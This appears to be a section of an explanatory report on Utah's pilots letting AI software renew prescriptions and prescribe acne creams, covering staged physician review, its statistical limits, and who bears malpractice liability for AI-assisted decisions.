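In Utah, software can issue some prescriptions before any doctor has looked at the case. Since 2024, a state office has been able to temporarily suspend particular rules for a company that wants to test an AI product. The office's first medical agreements covered refills. Under a January 2026 agreement, Doctronic's system renews existing prescriptions for chronic conditions but cannot change a dose, start a new drug or handle controlled substances.

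On 20 April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend the pilot immediately, in a letter that 11 of its 14 members signed. The Utah Department of Commerce refused the next day in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), because a physician was still approving every refill. The board was more concerned about what would happen once that stopped. In May the consumer group Public Citizen made the same objection in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), warning that human review would become episodic instead of continuous.

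Nolla Health's pilot, which began on 5 October 2026, goes further because its software diagnoses acne and starts treatment. The patient pays $4.99 a month, answers questions and scans their face with a phone. The table shows the stages described in ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026).

| Patients | What physicians do | Length |
|---|---|---|
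| First 100 | Two independently approve each prescription before the patient gets it | At least 4 weeks |
| Up to 500 | One reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | At least 8 weeks |
| Later patients | One reviews a 10% sample each month, and every escalation or side effect | Rest of the one-year pilot |

To move to the next stage, the company must show 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events, and get the state's written approval. Fixed rules limit the model at every stage. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the software may prescribe only low-risk creams and gels, such as tretinoin and azelaic acid. It must either block or refer to a clinician any patient who is under 18, is pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne. After a severe adverse event, physicians must go back to reviewing every case.

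These are small numbers of patients for proving safety. If none of the first 100 has a serious reaction, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, and if none of the first 500 does, it could still be 0.6%. The monthly sample also finds rare errors slowly. Suppose the software writes 1,000 prescriptions a month and five are harmful mistakes. A 10% sample has about a 41% chance of including at least one of them in the first month and a 79% chance within three months. That may be acceptable for an acne cream, because patients can stop using it and complain if their skin gets worse, but it would not be for a drug that affects heart rhythm. The state has removed one such drug, flecainide, from Doctronic's list.

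Agreement with physicians is also an imperfect target. According to State of Utah slides on Doctronic's early results, clinicians agreed with the system about as often as they agreed with each other. That is reassuring, but physicians who see the software's recommendation first may anchor on it, which would inflate the agreement rate. The state has also changed the number of filled prescriptions Doctronic needs before moving to the second phase from 250 in total to 250 in each group of drugs, so a good record on one group no longer counts towards another.

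Utah can suspend only its own rules. Nolla's software analyses photographs for a medical purpose and advises patients directly, so it looks like a medical device under the FDA's guidance. But in July, Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the FDA had signalled it did not plan to intervene in the refill pilots.

Acne is a reasonable place to start. The treatment does little harm to someone who does not need it, so having a doctor approve each prescription prevents little harm. The wait and the fee, meanwhile, may keep people from getting treated at all. Nolla's medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that the software would also free dermatologists to deal with melanoma (*Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*). The pilot has no control group, so it cannot show whether patients do better than they would with a dermatologist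 or a pharmacy cream.

### Who answers for the decision

Each of these prescriptions is still issued under a physician's name and licence. Whether that makes the physician accountable in any meaningful way is part of a larger dispute.

Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman, who worked on the study of emergency records, defend the doctor's role in a commentary described in UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026). They accept that AI can match or beat doctors at some kinds of diagnosis, but they argue that choosing a treatment is different because it means deciding which risks a particular patient should accept, and no answer is correct for everyone. For example, guidelines might favour a blood thinner for an 84-year-old who falls often and fears a bleed more than a stroke. Not prescribing it may be good medicine, but someone has to answer for departing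 from the guideline. A doctor who must answer for the decision and expects to see the patient again weighs the options differently from "a system with nothing to lose".

Parsons and Rodman say the doctor's ownership is real only if the doctor "still reasons about the decision and holds a stake in its outcome".

Ben Green, who ran the experiments on risk scores with Yiling Chen, thinks the law usually fails to secure this. In a 2022 paper on government algorithms, he examined 41 policies that require or encourage human oversight and found two flaws. People mostly cannot provide the oversight described in the policies, because they struggle to judge when an algorithm is wrong. The policies are nevertheless written as if people can, so agencies feel safe adopting tools they would otherwise have to defend. When something goes wrong, the official who approved the output takes the blame, while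 the company that built the tool and the managers who bought it avoid it. Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show by experiment that the planned oversight works, before the public reviews the proposal.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Parsons and Rodman argue about what doctors should do, while Green argues about what overseers manage to do. A doctor who discusses a choice with a patient for 20 minutes meets the condition in the commentary. A clinician who clears 60 alerts in a shift probably does not, and calling that clinician accountable only makes them easier to blame.

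Having a stake in the outcome can also distort a decision. Judges who fear blame for a mistaken release may detain too many people, and doctors who fear a lawsuit may order tests that don't help the patient. Parsons and Rodman are right that responsibility changes how people decide, but whether it improves their decisions depends on whether they are held accountable for doing too much as well as too little.

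In the last stage of Nolla's pilot, the named physician will not have seen most of the prescriptions, so by the commentary's own standard they cannot take responsibility for each decision. They could reasonably take responsibility for the rules the software follows when prescribing, as a doctor does for a standing order that nurses carry out, provided they can change those rules and see the results.

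### Liability for following and for overriding

In American malpractice law, a doctor is liable for harm caused by care that falls below the standard of a reasonably competent colleague. Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen analyzed in 2019 what this implies for doctors who receive AI advice. The table adapts their analysis to cases where the doctor's wrong choice harms the patient.

| Model recommends | Doctor | Doctor liable? |
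|---|---|---|
| Usual care | Follows | Probably not |
| Usual care | Overrides | Probably |
| Unusual care | Follows | Probably |
| Unusual care | Overrides | Probably not |

The legally safest course for a doctor is to give the usual care whatever the model recommends. The model then adds little for the patients it could help most, those for whom the usual treatment is wrong. This will change if following a well-tested model becomes the usual care, because a doctor who ignored the model would then be departing from the standard.

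Juries may not follow the table. In a 2021 experiment by Kevin Tobia and colleagues, 2,000 American adults judged invented malpractice cases. Doctors who accepted a model's advice to give the usual care reduced their risk of blame, but those who gave the usual care against the model's advice got no similar protection. Michael Bernstein and colleagues reported in 2025 that people were more likely to hold a radiologist liable for missing an abnormality if an AI system had flagged it.

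Doctors who expect to be judged in hindsight have more reason to treat every alert. Suppose a doctor examines 100 patients with sepsis alerts and reasonably decides that 80 do not have sepsis, but one of the 80 does. A jury will hear only about that patient and see a computer record of the doctor dismissing a correct warning. It may never learn that the other 79 dismissals spared people unnecessary antibiotics. Hospitals can partly protect doctors by recording the reason for each override at the time, and courts could admit evidence of how often the alert is wrong.

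Patients may find it harder to recover damages from the software's maker. Under an American doctrine that courts developed for drugs, a manufacturer that properly warns the doctor usually does not have to warn the patient. A software company could argue that the same rule applies when doctors use its product, so keeping a human decider may protect the company as well as the patient. European law is moving the other way. A 2024 directive treats software as a product, so people injured by a defect can claim compensation without proving that the maker was careless. It covers products sold from 9 December 2026.

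Utah's agreements require companies to carry malpractice insurance that covers AI, or to insure themselves, and prohibit them from broadly disclaiming liability in their terms of use. Patients keep their ordinary right to sue. The agreements do not determine how a court would divide the blame between the company and a physician who never saw the prescription.

American judges are immune from suits for damages over their judicial decisions, whether they followed a score or ignored it. A defendant can appeal, but under *Loomis* the appeal is unlikely to succeed if the judge gave enough independent reasons for the sentence. The trial judge in that case said afterwards that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, and Loomis had no way to prove otherwise.
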